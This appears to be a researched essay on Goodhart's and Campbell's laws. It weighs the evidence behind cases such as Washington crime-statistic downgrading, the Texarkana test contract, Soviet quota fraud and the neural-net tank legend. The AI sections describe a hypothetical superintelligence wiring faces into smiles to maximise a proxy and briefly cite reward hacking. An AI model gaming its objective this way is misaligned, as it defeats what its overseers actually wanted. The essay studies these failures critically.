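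Seidman and Couzens reasoned that thieves do not know or care about the $50 line, so thefts on either side of it should rise and fall together. Inflation should also slowly increase the share of thefts above the line, as it did in other large cities. In Washington the two series had moved roughly in parallel since 1962. From July 1967 to August 1969, each additional large theft in a month went with about 1.24 additional small ones, and the large thefts accounted for 81% of the variation in the small ones. From September 1969 to June 1971, they accounted for about 9%. A statistical test gave very strong evidence that the relation had changed, although Seidman and Couzens warned that the data did not fully meet the test's assumptions.

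The police had an innocent explanation. Stations used to note petty thefts in local complaint books, which Wilson began to phase out in November 1969, and this change would have added many small thefts to the central records. Seidman and Couzens excluded all thefts under $5, the kind that had gone into the books, and found nearly the same pattern.

The accounting firm Ernst & Ernst later audited 440 thefts that police had valued at between $35 and $65. It found 74 errors, of which 64 made the crime look less serious and 9 made it look more serious. Honest mistakes should have been split more evenly. But the audit began with records from July 1969, a month before Wilson's appointment, so it cannot show whether undervaluation was worse under him than under his predecessor.

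Campbell cites this research for the claim that Nixon's crackdown "had as its main effect" the corruption of crime statistics. Seidman and Couzens concluded more cautiously that "at least part" of the recorded decline came from police downgrading thefts and, to a lesser extent, burglaries. By their figures, large thefts fell by 1,577 between the first halves of 1970 and 1971, so downgrading them could explain less than a third of the total decline. Car thefts fell by 1,167, or about a fifth, and the police could not have removed them from the Index by undervaluing the car.

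The evidence from other cities is mixed. Seidman and Couzens examined 29 more and found a similar pattern of thefts in six, including Baltimore, where patrolmen told a reporter that they had orders to downgrade crimes. More honest recording can also cause a sudden change in such figures. When a reformer reorganised the Chicago police, a change in bookkeeping raised recorded thefts from about 10,000 to about 30,000 a year.

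The Washington case does well on the checks. The Index was a poor measure of all crime, since victims left about a third of robberies and two-thirds of burglaries unreported, but the stable relation between large and small thefts suggests that officers had valued goods consistently before 1969. The pressure on commanders was strong. Wilson said in 1972 that he would probably lose his job if crime was not reduced. The timing and the failure of the innocent explanation both point to pressure as the cause. But the study found false reporting, which supports only the half of Campbell's law that concerns the indicator.

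### The Texarkana school contract

Campbell's best case of a measure damaging the work itself is a school programme in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas. Under a performance contract, a school district paid a company according to how much its pupils improved on tests. Hall and Stucker (1971), in *Performance Contracting in Education*, counted nearly 100 districts that had tried such contracts for reading and mathematics. Shanker Institute's *Performance Contracting* (1971), a newspaper column, gives the example of paying a company $100 for each pupil who made a year's progress in reading within one semester.

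In Texarkana the contractors brought teaching machines and individual lessons for children who had fallen behind. Campbell, citing a 1971 article by the education researcher Robert Stake, reports that an outside evaluator discovered they were teaching the answers to questions from the final test. The contractors replied that they had met the agreed goal, which was to raise scores on that test.

The pupils gave the answers themselves and nobody had to falsify a score, but the answers no longer showed how well the pupils could read or calculate. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be valuable under "normal teaching aimed at general competence", but that they lose this value and distort the teaching once the scores become its goal.

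He also passes on rumours of subtler methods in similar programmes. Supposedly, some teachers gave the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that later gains would look larger, and others taught only the pupils with the lowest scores. The lowest scores partly reflect bad luck, just as the highest partly reflect good luck, so these pupils could be expected to do better on the next test without learning anything. A company paid by the gain could make money by deliberately using this regressional effect.

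Texarkana passes the third and fourth checks more clearly than any other case here, because a contractor with no payment at stake would have little reason to teach those answers. It passes the second if Campbell was right about ordinary teaching. But Campbell does not say how many questions the contractors taught, or how much the children learned compared with other pupils. In *An Evaluation of Performance Contracting for HEW*, a RAND review of eight programmes including Texarkana, Carpenter (1971) found that pupils in the contractors' classes seemed more self-reliant and more interested in learning than pupils in regular ones. The fact that the test scores had lost their meaning therefore does not prove that the pupils were worse off.

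### Which law came first

Most people know the idea by Goodhart's name, but Jeff Rodamar argued in a 2017 paper that Campbell had it before Goodhart. Manheim, who cites Rodamar, writes that Campbell "seems to have discovered the concept first".

Campbell presented a version of his paper in Hungary the year before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. This order is easy to miss because Manheim, like many others, cites Goodhart's remark from 1975 and Campbell's paper from 1979, when the journal *Evaluation and Program Planning* reprinted it.

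Campbell had made part of the argument even earlier. In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), he warned anyone who wanted to use official records as social indicators to expect "politically motivated changes in record keeping". Seidman and Couzens quoted this warning in their study of Washington and took their method from the same article. Campbell then cited their findings in support of his law. The crime figures were independent of him, but the researchers were looking for an effect he had predicted.

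In 1969 Campbell warned that an indicator could be corrupted, but not yet that the work it measures could be damaged. He gave this first half of his law six years before Goodhart stated his own. He can't be credited with anticipating Goodhart's point that a relation between quantities can fail when the authorities rely on it for control, because none of his examples concerns such a relation.

Others noticed before Goodhart and Campbell that targets distort behaviour. Campbell credits V. F. Ridgway's 1956 "pessimistic essay" on performance measures. He also cites two studies of Soviet factories, by David Granick (1954) and Joseph Berliner (1957).

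## The nail factory and the record of Soviet output targets

In the usual version of the nail story that Campbell and the LessWrong contributor told, Soviet planners first set a quota by number and get tiny nails, then switch to a quota by weight and get a few enormous ones.

### A cartoon in *Krokodil*

Users of Skeptics Stack Exchange, a website where volunteers check popular claims, traced the giant nail to a cartoon in *Krokodil*, a Soviet satirical magazine. In it, a factory manager shows off a single huge nail hanging from a crane. When a worker asks who needs a nail like that, the manager replies that this is a trifle and the main thing is that they fulfilled the plan for nails in one go. Readers have to infer that the plan was measured by weight, since the caption does not mention it. The tiny nails in the other half of the story seem to have come from elsewhere.

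One user dates the cartoon to 1954 and gives the issue and page (no. 5, page 5), but relies on unnamed sources. A participant in the LessWrong discussion dated it to about 1960. The 1954 date is easier to check because it is more precise, and it affects how much we can rely on a second version of the story.

In 1957 *Newsweek* placed the factory in "Kubishev", evidently Kuibyshev, a city on the Volga. In the passage that Skeptics Stack Exchange quotes, the manager beat a quota by making only small nails. When builders reported a shortage of large ones, planners switched the quota from number to weight, and he made only large ones. He never made medium nails, because neither quota rewarded them. This version is easier to believe than the cartoon because its large nails are an ordinary size, but the passage doesn't name the manager, date the events or cite a document. If the cartoon appeared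 in 1954, *Newsweek* may have picked up a Soviet joke and printed it as news. Alternatively, the cartoonist may have been exaggerating something that a real factory had done.

Later writers added details. The American economist Paul Craig Roberts remembered a cartoon in which the manager receives the Order of Lenin, a high Soviet decoration, while two cranes hold up the nail. Curated SQL's *Goodhart's Law and KPIs*, a blog post about business metrics, quotes a version by Alexander Arvidsson that dates the quotas to 1974, some twenty years after the cartoon. Arvidsson also reverses the order of events, putting the giant nails before the tiny ones. He gives no source for either change.

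The cartoon is poor evidence about any factory, but it suggests that Soviet readers already knew factories met plans with useless goods, because they could not have found it funny otherwise. The censors also let it through. Harrison (2009), in *Forging Success*, an archival study of Soviet managers, points out that the authorities released press reports only to support their policies of the time. The authorities were apparently content to see managers ridiculed for meeting plans this way.

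### Plans, bonuses and the next target

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, set the country's economic priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories and farms. A factory's main goal was usually gross output, the total amount it made, whether or not anybody wanted it. A declassified CIA report lists the state bank, the Ministry of State Control and the Communist Party as external controls on how enterprises carried out their plans.

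Harrison writes that quotas in industry were usually set in rubles, at prices the planners fixed, rather than by weight or number as in the popular story. Quotas for food and timber were set by weight or volume, and some industrial products, including sheet steel, also had targets in tons.

Factory directors had strong reasons to reach 100% of the plan. Berliner (1957), in *Factory and Manager in the USSR*, estimated that a director who missed the monthly output target by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his basic salary, and in some cases up to 200%. For example, a director with a salary of 1,000 rubles and a 30% bonus would earn 1,000 rubles at 99% of the plan and 1,300 at 100%. Repeated failure could also damage his career. His management team shared in the bonus, so they had reason to help him reach the target by whatever means.

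Beating the plan by a wide margin also brought generous rewards, but planners who saw a factory produce 120% of its quota were likely to ask for more the next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A sensible director therefore tried to negotiate a low quota and then stayed close to it. Harrison found 16 cases in the archives where investigators recorded the percentage of the quota that a dishonest manager had claimed. Although these managers were inventing their figures and could have claimed much more, the lowest claim was 100% and the median was 100.9%.

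The economist David Granick had drawn attention to such incentives in the 1950s. In a later paper on economic innovation, Granick (1978) considered a model in which managers obey rules and get no reward or punishment for their success indicators, the figures by which their superiors judge them. He rejected the model as very far from Soviet conditions in any period.

### A weight target in an invented factory

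A target in tons lets the director choose which nails to make. Suppose a factory has 1,000 machine-hours a month, and one hour produces either 0.1 tons of small nails or 0.3 tons of large ones. Builders need 60 tons of small nails, which take 600 hours to make, and 120 tons of large ones, which take 400. The factory can therefore meet their needs exactly, producing 180 tons in total.

If the factory spends *h* hours on small nails and the rest on large ones, its output in tons is

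0.1*h* + 0.3(1,000 − *h*) = 300 − 0.2*h*

Each hour the director moves from small nails to large ones adds 0.2 tons to the total. The ministry sets a target of 200 tons. The director can reach it without buying a machine or hiring anyone by cutting the time spent on small nails from 600 hours to 500. The ministry sees that he has succeeded and raises the target by 20 tons in each of the next two years.

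| Monthly target | Small nails (tons) | Large nails (tons) | Total (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, builders get what they need | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| 200 tons | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 220 tons | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| 240 tons | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| 39.5 million nails | 70 | 90 | 160 |

The figures in the director's reports are all true. By the third year, they show that output has risen by a third, although the machines run no longer and no faster than before. Builders get half the small nails they need and 90 tons of large ones they have no use for.

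The last row shows a quota by number. If a small nail weighs 2 grams and a large one 20 grams, an hour produces 50,000 small nails or 15,000 large ones. The original mix came to 36 million nails, and a director with a target of 39.5 million meets it by making more small nails and fewer large ones. A quota by weight also gives him reason to distort the mix, but toward large nails.

The director never makes only large nails, even though that would give him 300 tons. His bonus depends on reaching the target, and if he showed the ministry what the factory could do, it might raise the target to 300 tons, which he could never beat by changing the mix. His steel allocation would probably be too small anyway. Under these incentives, the mix shifts slightly towards heavier goods each year, but nobody has a reason to make a single giant nail.

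With a quota in rubles, the director's choice of which nails to make depends on their prices. If small nails cost 300 rubles a ton and large ones 100, an hour's output of either is worth 30 rubles, and the director gains nothing by changing the mix. If both cost the same, an hour's output of large nails is again worth three times as much. Planners would have had to set the right relative prices for every size of every product and revise them whenever production methods changed.

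### Steel sheet, chandeliers and sofas

The Western economists who first described these distortions could not visit Soviet factories freely or read their files, so they relied on the Soviet press and on people who had left the country. Granick's *Management of the Industrial Firm in the USSR* (1954) is a study of the individual firm in heavy industry, with two chapters on how the authorities measured a firm's success. It is therefore more useful as evidence of how officials judged steel and machinery plants than of how they judged plants that made consumer goods.

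Berliner spent seven months among former Soviet citizens living as displaced persons in Germany, and his book combines their accounts with published Soviet material. His interviews were part of a Harvard project under contract to the US Air Force, and he wrote in his preface of "a life under tyranny". Neither he nor his informants were neutral. But the informants described routines they had taken part in, many of which, such as holding secret stocks of materials, were illegal and would not have appeared in official reports. They could say how managers got by in the 1930s and 1940s, but not what share of factories behaved this way.

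The British economist Alec Nove published *The problem of "success indicators" in Soviet industry* in 1958. In later books he gave examples close to the nail story. Soviet sheet steel was too heavy because the plan was in tons, and a mill that accepted orders for thin sheet risked missing its target. Sheet glass was too heavy and paper too thick for the same reason. Lorries made pointless journeys because their plans were in ton-kilometres, the weight of a load multiplied by the distance it travels. Nove called such examples "semi-anecdotal". He was a specialist who read the Soviet press closely, and his examples agree with one another, but he gave no figures for how much steel was too thick or what it cost the users.

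Nove also quoted Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, who complained in 1959 that chandeliers were heavy because their production was planned in tons. Khrushchev also said that furniture factories made sofas too large because that was the easiest way to fulfil a plan set in rubles. *Pravda*, the party's newspaper, printed his remarks on 2 July. Khrushchev had no reason to make the planned economy look foolish, so his complaint is good evidence that the problem existed and that the leadership knew about it. But he may have chosen the most ridiculous cases, and it suited him to blame managers instead of the planners who set their targets.

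A more specific case concerns a factory in Tambov, a city south-east of Moscow, that made equipment for the chemical industry. A Skeptics Stack Exchange user found the case in the book *Planning Problems in the USSR*. The factory avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its plan was in tons. The case resembles the nail story, but the place is real and the product is believable. It also shows a harm that the joke leaves out, since the old equipment presumably still worked but customers never got the better models.

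Two stories about shoes on the same website illustrate both ways of raising an output figure. The sociologist Myles Kelleher describes a factory that made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes instead of the men's shoes people needed, because smaller shoes took less leather. This is distorted action, since the factory made the shoes and counted them correctly. In his memoirs, Meyer Kron recalled false reporting at a factory that labelled cut but unassembled leather as complete shoes.

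### False accounting in the party's files

Soviet managers called fictional additions to a plan report *pripiski*, or "add-ons". Several of Berliner's informants said that managers rarely risked taking a figure "out of the air", but often borrowed output from the next month to complete the current month's plan. Emigrants interviewed later also described small lies as widespread and big ones as rare.

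After the Soviet archives opened, Harrison compared these memories with records that officials had never meant to publish. One set summarizes 59 of the 160 trials that followed a secret decree of July 1946 against false reporting. The other covers 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members, considered proven. Where the records give the size of the fraud, it averaged 25% of the plan in the trials and 22% in the party's cases.

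These averages are much larger than the emigrants' accounts suggest, but they do not refute those accounts. Officials probably selected the most serious cases for Moscow's attention, and 88 cases in twenty years is very few for a country with tens of thousands of enterprises. Harrison argues that far more petty frauds went unrecorded. His estimate of how many is an informed guess, because it borrows a ratio of minor to major misconduct from research on scientists who falsify data. The files are much better evidence of how individual frauds worked than of how common fraud was.

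In August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk, in the Urals, reported that it had met its monthly plan, but it did not complete the plan until 15 September. This left it behind for September, and by the last day of the month 44% of the September plan was still outstanding. The regional party secretary knew, and told the director to make up the shortfall quietly. On 2 October the factory reported that it had fulfilled 100.3% of the plan. It then won third prize in a national competition between factories, and the workers, who knew it had not earned the prize, began to grumble. Harrison thinks this is probably how the scheme came to light.

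The factory did build the tanks, about two weeks late, but in other cases the goods never existed. In late 1960, officials in Ovruch, a district in Ukraine, issued receipts to collective farms for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms were supposed to deliver in spring. The state paid 340 rubles a ton for them. When spring came, the farms had no potatoes to deliver, so they bought the nonexistent potatoes back at the retail price of 700 rubles a ton. The farms lost 720,000 rubles but could show that they had met the plan, and the state purchasing office could show a normal profit. People in the industrial cities of eastern Ukraine went without potatoes.

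In 1958, officials near Kalinin, north-west of Moscow, sent farm workers to Moscow, Leningrad and neighbouring towns to buy butter and other dairy products in shops. To meet a target for dairy products, they then sold these to the state as the farms' own produce. They obtained one and a half tons this way. The farms lost money on every kilo because shops charged more than the state paid, and the state counted the same butter twice.

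The largest scandal of this kind took place in Riazan, a rural province 185 kilometres from Moscow. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Riazan's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, made extravagant promises, and Khrushchev publicly endorsed them. According to Harrison, who draws on work by the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, the province at first reported astonishing increases. Farms slaughtered large numbers of animals, including horses. Officials counted future deliveries as already made, and provinces passed the same meat around so that each could count it. By October 1960 Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. The scandal broke in January 1961, and Larionov shot himself.

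The Riazan case would be a better example for AI writers than the nail factory, because it has a named official, a dated target and documents, and it includes both false reporting and distorted action.

### Shortages, prices and captive customers

A critic of the nail story could accept all this evidence and still deny that the indicators were the main problem. A factory whose steel doesn't arrive cannot make the right nails, however its superiors measure output. Planners in Moscow could not know what millions of customers wanted, so a factory that followed its instructions exactly might still make the wrong things. In the invented factory, better prices would have removed the director's reason to change the mix. In a market, builders who needed small nails would buy them from someone else, and even a company that paid its managers by the ton would have to stop making heavy nails when nobody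 bought them.

Soviet customers had no such choice. In *Newsweek*'s version of the story, the builders complain to the authorities and wait for a new quota. In the party's files, Harrison found that buyers often helped to hide missing deliveries to keep the supplier's goodwill, although they were the people most likely to notice them. Harrison also describes apartment blocks in Cheliabinsk that city leaders accepted as finished in the last days of 1960, although they lacked floors, plaster or water, and in some cases roofs. The future residents had no say and could only protest afterwards.

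This is also the best reply to the critic. When customers will take whatever they can get, their dissatisfaction does not hurt the factory, and the director needs to worry only about the planner's figure. Shortages gave the indicators their power more than they acted as a rival cause of waste. *Factory and Manager in an Era of Reform*, which summarises Berliner's findings, attributes managers' behaviour to the combination of demanding output plans and chronic shortages. Managers hoarded labour and materials, rushed to meet quotas at the end of each period, and made whatever was easy to produce rather than what customers needed.

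The indicators probably made the shortages worse. Directors who feared missing their quotas secretly hoarded materials, which left less for other factories and gave the directors there more reason to hoard.

But if the indicators did so much damage because nothing else restrained the factories, they should do less damage where customers can refuse the goods. None of these sources separates the effect of the indicators from the effect of the missing restraints well enough to show how much of the waste would have remained if Soviet planners had used a better measure.

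### The four checks

The nail factory story fails the first check because its sources are a cartoon and a magazine report that names a city but no plant. The broader claim that Soviet factories chose products to suit their indicators passes, supported by Khrushchev's complaint, the Tambov factory and Nove's examples. The party's own files prove that false reporting occurred.

The second check is whether gross output was ever a good proxy. Campbell and the LessWrong contributor both thought it was, but neither gave figures. There is hardly any period to examine before output was rewarded, because the Soviet system rewarded it from the start, in the late 1920s. Harrison found investigations of elaborate frauds from as early as 1934.

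In the invented factory, weight is a reasonable guide to value as long as the mix of products stays the same. A factory that makes 10% more of everything has probably done 10% more good. Weight becomes misleading when the mix changes. This weakness existed before anyone offered a bonus, since 300 tons of large nails were never worth more to builders than the 180 tons they had asked for, but the bonus gave directors a reason to exploit it. Gross output was therefore probably a better measure for coal, where one ton is much like another, than for furniture or machinery.

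Nove proposed a further defence of Soviet figures, which he called the law of equal cheating. If managers exaggerate by the same proportion every year, the statistics overstate the level of output but get its growth right. Suppose true output rises from 100 to 120 and managers always add 10%. They report 110 and then 132, and growth is still 20%. If the exaggeration grows from 10% to 20%, the second report is 144 and growth appears to be 31%. Harrison's evidence is against equal cheating. The party's cases came in three waves, in wartime, around 1952 and in 1960, and the average fraud was larger in years with more cases. If crackdowns had caused the waves, the average fraud should have been smaller in those years, because more minor offences would have been caught.

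The third check is easy to pass. Directors' incomes and careers depended on meeting the plan, and the campaign of 1946 and 1947 led to four death sentences for falsifying reports on it. In calmer times the authorities were lenient, which lowered the risk of lying about the target without easing the pressure to reach it. Four out of five of the party's cases ended with a transfer to another post or a milder penalty.

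False reporting clearly passes the fourth check, because nobody would buy back nonexistent potatoes at twice the price except to satisfy a plan. The Tambov factory also passes, because a lighter machine was a disadvantage only under a target in tons. The indicators were one cause of the general poor quality and scarcity of Soviet goods, along with the shortages and the lack of choice.

The Riazan case complicates the usual moral about gaming targets. Khrushchev's target was far beyond what the farms could produce, and officials could have come close to it honestly only by slaughtering still more of the herds that future supplies depended on. Harrison concludes that meeting part of the plan "with lies rather than meat" left consumers better off in the long run.

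## The neural network that was said to detect tanks

The Soviet directors knew what their customers needed but chose to meet the plan instead. In AI writers' story about an army and its tanks, the project fails even though nobody lies or earns a bonus.

The army wants a computer that can spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers collect 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They train a neural network on half of each group until it sorts them all correctly, then try it on the other half, which it also sorts perfectly. But when the Pentagon tries the network on other photographs, it does no better than chance. All the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

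Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, told the story this way in *Magical Categories* (2008). He added that he had seen several versions but had never found the original source.

### Versions of the story

Gwern Branwen, who publishes research essays on his website, spent years looking for the story's source and collected dozens of retellings in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The people who told it include the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. Neil Fraser put it on a web page, a lecturer at Rice University told it to computer science students, Gordon Rugg used it in a statistics textbook, and Blay Whitby used it in a beginner's guide to AI.

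| Version | Pictures | What the network had learned | How the error came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992 | Woods with and without tanks | Sunshine meant tanks | The researchers took more pictures to make sure |
| Fraser, 1998 | Trees with and without tanks | Cloud meant tanks | The Pentagon ordered new photographs |
| Rice lecture, 2002 | Friendly and enemy tanks | Flattering photographs meant friends, blurry ones enemies | Robot tanks fired at everything or nothing |
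| Hayles, 2006 | Real tanks and plywood ones | Clouds | The network failed on a third set of pictures |
| Rugg, 2007 | NATO and Warsaw Pact tanks | Arizona sun or winter gloom | A demonstration to the military went wrong |
| Minsky, 2011 | Forest with and without tanks | One roll of film was darker | The researchers found out within hours |
| Whitby, 2012 | An army range with and without tanks | The angle of the shadows | The network "saw" a tank completely hidden by a dune |

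The date also varies between versions. The Dreyfus brothers set the story in the early days of neural networks, Fraser in the 1980s, and the Rice lecturer in the Gulf War of 1991. Those who give a source cite a recent one, usually Hubert Dreyfus, who gives no source himself.

Many people who repeated the story suspected it was false. The Dreyfus brothers called it a "legend" in their 1992 article, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he repeated the story in a book the same year. Jeff Kaufman noticed the change while looking for the story's source, a search he describes in *Detecting Tanks*. Fraser wrote, "This story might be apocryphal, but it doesn't really matter."

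That 1992 article is the earliest printed version Branwen found. A BBC documentary had broadcast a similar story in November 1991. The 1972 edition of Dreyfus's book does not contain the story. One person told Branwen he had heard it in a university course in 1990, and another remembered hearing a version in 1984 that had pigeons instead of a neural network. Both were recalling events from decades earlier, but their accounts suggest people were telling the story before anyone printed it.

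### Fredkin's question and the research at Philco

In February 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin wrote to Yudkowsky that he was the source of the story. About fifty years earlier, he had attended a meeting in Los Angeles where a speaker described training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks obviously came from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. He did not say in the email whether anyone tested this suggestion.

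Researchers did work on the problem in those years. In *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis*, Kanal and Randall (1964) used a two-level classifier to detect complex targets in aerial photographs. They did this work for the US Army at Philco, an American electronics company. The first level detected features in small overlapping areas of the photograph, and later stages combined the results into a decision.

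Their paper reports no failure like the one in the story. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the project's final reports. The Army then gave another group the money for the next stage. Kanal was describing his own work, and a failure could be hidden in the classified reports, but nobody has produced a document that records one.

The Philco researchers also knew that brightness could be a problem. In a 1962 report on the project's preliminary work, Harley, Bryan and colleagues described an operation called the Laplacian, which compares each point in a picture with the points around it. If a point has a brightness of 50 and its neighbours average 40, the difference is 10. In a photograph 30 units brighter throughout, the values are 80 and 70, and the difference is still 10. A system that receives only the differences cannot tell a sunny photograph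 from a dull one by its overall brightness. Branwen doubts that the system could have learned brightness, but he admits that he finds the 1964 description of this step hard to follow, so he has not proved it.

Branwen thinks Fredkin heard Kanal and Randall or their colleagues. In his account, people repeated Fredkin's question until it became a statement, and secrecy kept the researchers from correcting it. Later tellers then had to invent how the error was discovered, which would explain the many different endings.

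This reconstruction is plausible, but two details count against it. Fredkin remembered a random net that someone had trained, whereas Kanal wrote that his group calculated its weights by statistical methods "rather than iterative training procedures". Other researchers were working on tanks too. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a technical report that the CIA has released, lists an "Adaptive Learning Program" and "Tanks-Versus-Background" experiments. The speaker in Los Angeles could have come from a project like this one, although Branwen argues that tanks were not a major focus of early neural network research.

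The first check shows that the research happened and that somebody probably did raise the objection about sunshine. But the failure the story is about has no recorded place, date or witness.

### What Yudkowsky used the story for

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building that recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard found this absurd because he thought a superintelligent machine would surely recognise a smile at least as well as a person does.

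Yudkowsky answered with the tank story to argue that success in training guarantees nothing if the real cases differ even slightly from the training cases. The examples cannot fully determine what a program learns, because too many rules fit them. He calculated that a 256-by-256 black-and-white picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into two groups.

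The same arithmetic is easier to follow with pictures of four points, each either black or white. There are 16 such pictures. If a teacher labels 10 of them, each of the other 6 can still be labeled in two ways, so 2^6, or 64, different rules agree with all the teacher's labels. Which of these rules a program ends up with depends on how it learns. In Hibbard's case, both "smiles" and "smiles and molecular smiley faces" fit the training examples.

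Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for giving a machine motives, with one kind of neural network. This is a fair complaint about using the tank story against Hibbard's whole framework. But Hibbard's proposal did rely on a learned recogniser of happiness, and Yudkowsky's argument applies to any program that learns a category from examples.

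In the blog post, Yudkowsky said the story "might or might not be fact". He also told it in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection. The passage from that chapter quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, a LessWrong post, has no such caveat, except perhaps the phrase "Once upon a time". Yudkowsky published Fredkin's email on LessWrong, but a later edited text of *Magical Categories* has only the original caveat and does not mention Fredkin.

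Branwen, who shares Yudkowsky's concerns about AI, wants writers to drop the story altogether. He argues that a legend cannot show how common such errors are, and that it makes AI failures seem obvious and funny when real ones may be neither. The AI Incident Database has since listed his article, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, as a report on an incident titled "Image Classification of Battle Tanks".

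### Poor data or a failed proxy

In the story, the network learned a feature that happened to accompany the right answer in the training examples but not elsewhere. Machine learning researchers would call this problem dataset bias.

In the version with 200 photographs, the rules "say yes if there is a tank" and "say yes if it is cloudy" both score 100%, even on the photographs the researchers held back, because those were taken on the same days as the rest. Testing on held-back photographs can expose overfitting, but not an accidental correlation that runs through the whole collection. On new photographs where half the tanks are in sunshine and half the empty scenes are cloudy, the weather rule drops to 50%.

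Photographing each scene in a mix of weather would have helped. Suppose 20 of the 100 tank pictures had been taken on sunny days and 20 of the 100 empty ones on cloudy days. A network that judged by the weather would then have scored 80% and one that looked for tanks 100%, so training would have favoured looking for tanks.

Goodhart's law concerns a different failure from the one in the tank story, and Yudkowsky's own essay contains an example. He argues that if Hibbard succeeded in teaching a machine exactly what people mean by a smile, the machine would wire people's faces into permanent smiles once it was powerful enough. It would have learned the category perfectly. The failure would come from maximizing smiles when people wanted happiness, so more photographs of smiles would not prevent it.

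Branwen makes the same distinction between a wrong objective and dataset bias. He writes that when the objective is wrong, a better algorithm makes the result more useless or more dangerous. He expects dataset bias to become less of a problem as networks learn from larger and more varied data, because a trick that works on one kind of picture fails on others. He also thinks the error tends to limit itself when a system keeps learning, because the system's mistakes supply new examples.

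There is still a good case for calling the tank story a proxy failure. The army's goal was a program that finds tanks in the field, and its proxy was the score on a set of photographs. If the army had first tested human analysts on the photographs, the analysts would have looked for tanks, and those with the best scores would probably have done best in the field too. Training searches a far wider range of rules, including some no analyst would think of, and keeps whatever scores well, so the score stops predicting success in the field. This resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. Rogero's survey of reward hacking is similarly broad, listing the pneumonia program beside the boat that circled for bonuses.

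On this reading, the story would pass the third check, because training is a form of optimization pressure. It would pass the second only for human analysts. For computer programs, the score was worthless from the start, since a simple light meter would have scored perfectly on these photographs without any training. The story would mostly fail the fourth check for the same reason. The search for a high score explains why the researchers ended up with a weather detector, but the flaw was already in the photographs, and mixing sunny and cloudy days would have removed it without reducing the pressure on the score. Even if the story were true, it would be a better example of careless data collection than of Goodhart's law.

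### Documented cases of the same error

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich had heard the legend but still made the same mistake in a project that trained a program to recognise 54 classes of insects. The specimens were kept in vials of alcohol, boxed by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles in the alcohol looked different on different days. The program did surprisingly well, but a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influence the answer, showed that its answers depended on the bubbles rather than the insects. Dietterich advised randomising the order of the photographs even without knowing what might go wrong.

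Writers could use this case in place of the tank story with almost no other changes, and the person responsible tells it himself. But it doesn't show how much of the accuracy depended on the bubbles. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros measured this kind of dependence in more ordinary data. They trained classifiers on one widely used collection of pictures and tested them on the same kind of object in another. A program that had learned to recognise cars from a collection called ImageNet was right 57% of the time on cars from ImageNet, but only 36% of the time on cars from another collection, PASCAL. So part of what it had learned was peculiar to ImageNet, but unlike the network in the legend, it had also learned something about cars.

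Another popular replacement for the tank story has become a legend too. In a 2017 article, Evgeniy Nikolaychuk described a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from dogs but had learned to detect snow. The network existed, but Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained it badly for a 2016 paper. They wanted to know whether people would notice the fault when a program called LIME showed them the reasons for each answer, and almost all the participants did.

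It is not always clear whether a correlate is accidental. Journalists reported that a program for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them. If dermatologists keep doing this, the ruler remains useful evidence and the program may lose no accuracy in practice, but it would fail in a clinic that measures every growth.

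Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) describes a military program that was right only 25% of the time although it was "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". An official said the cause was the wrong training data. This case matches the legend only in part, because unsuitable data can ruin a program even if it contains no accidental correlation for the program to learn. In a comment below the article, a reader told the story of the tanks in the trees, which he called "old and apocryphal".

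## The McNamara fallacy and the anecdotes told about McNamara

People usually repeat the best-known stories about Robert McNamara, like the one about the tanks, without saying who first told them. The term "McNamara fallacy" has a clearer origin. Daniel Yankelovich, an American social scientist who had founded a market research firm, introduced it to an audience of salespeople in autumn 1971.

### A speech to sales executives

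Yankelovich gave the speech, "The New Odds", on 15 October 1971 at a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York. Zornow, the president of Kodak, spoke to the same club that day (*The Meaning of Marketing*, 1971), which supports the date. On 15 November the trade magazine *Sales Management* printed an article by Yankelovich, "Interpreting the New Life Styles", with nearly the same wording.

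In the article, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes*, Yankelovich applied the term to complex problems full of intangibles and described a four-step decline. People first measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went. Next they disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary number, which he called artificial and misleading. Then they presume that whatever is hard to measure isn't important, which he called blindness. Finally they say it doesn't exist, which he called suicide.

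Short versions of the list, such as Jono's in *The McNamara Fallacy*, an illustrated newsletter, often omit the practice of giving an arbitrary number to what can't easily be measured. With that omitted, putting a figure on everything seems like an easy cure for the fallacy. Yankelovich saw that a manager who invents a score for customer loyalty may be no better informed than one who ignores loyalty.

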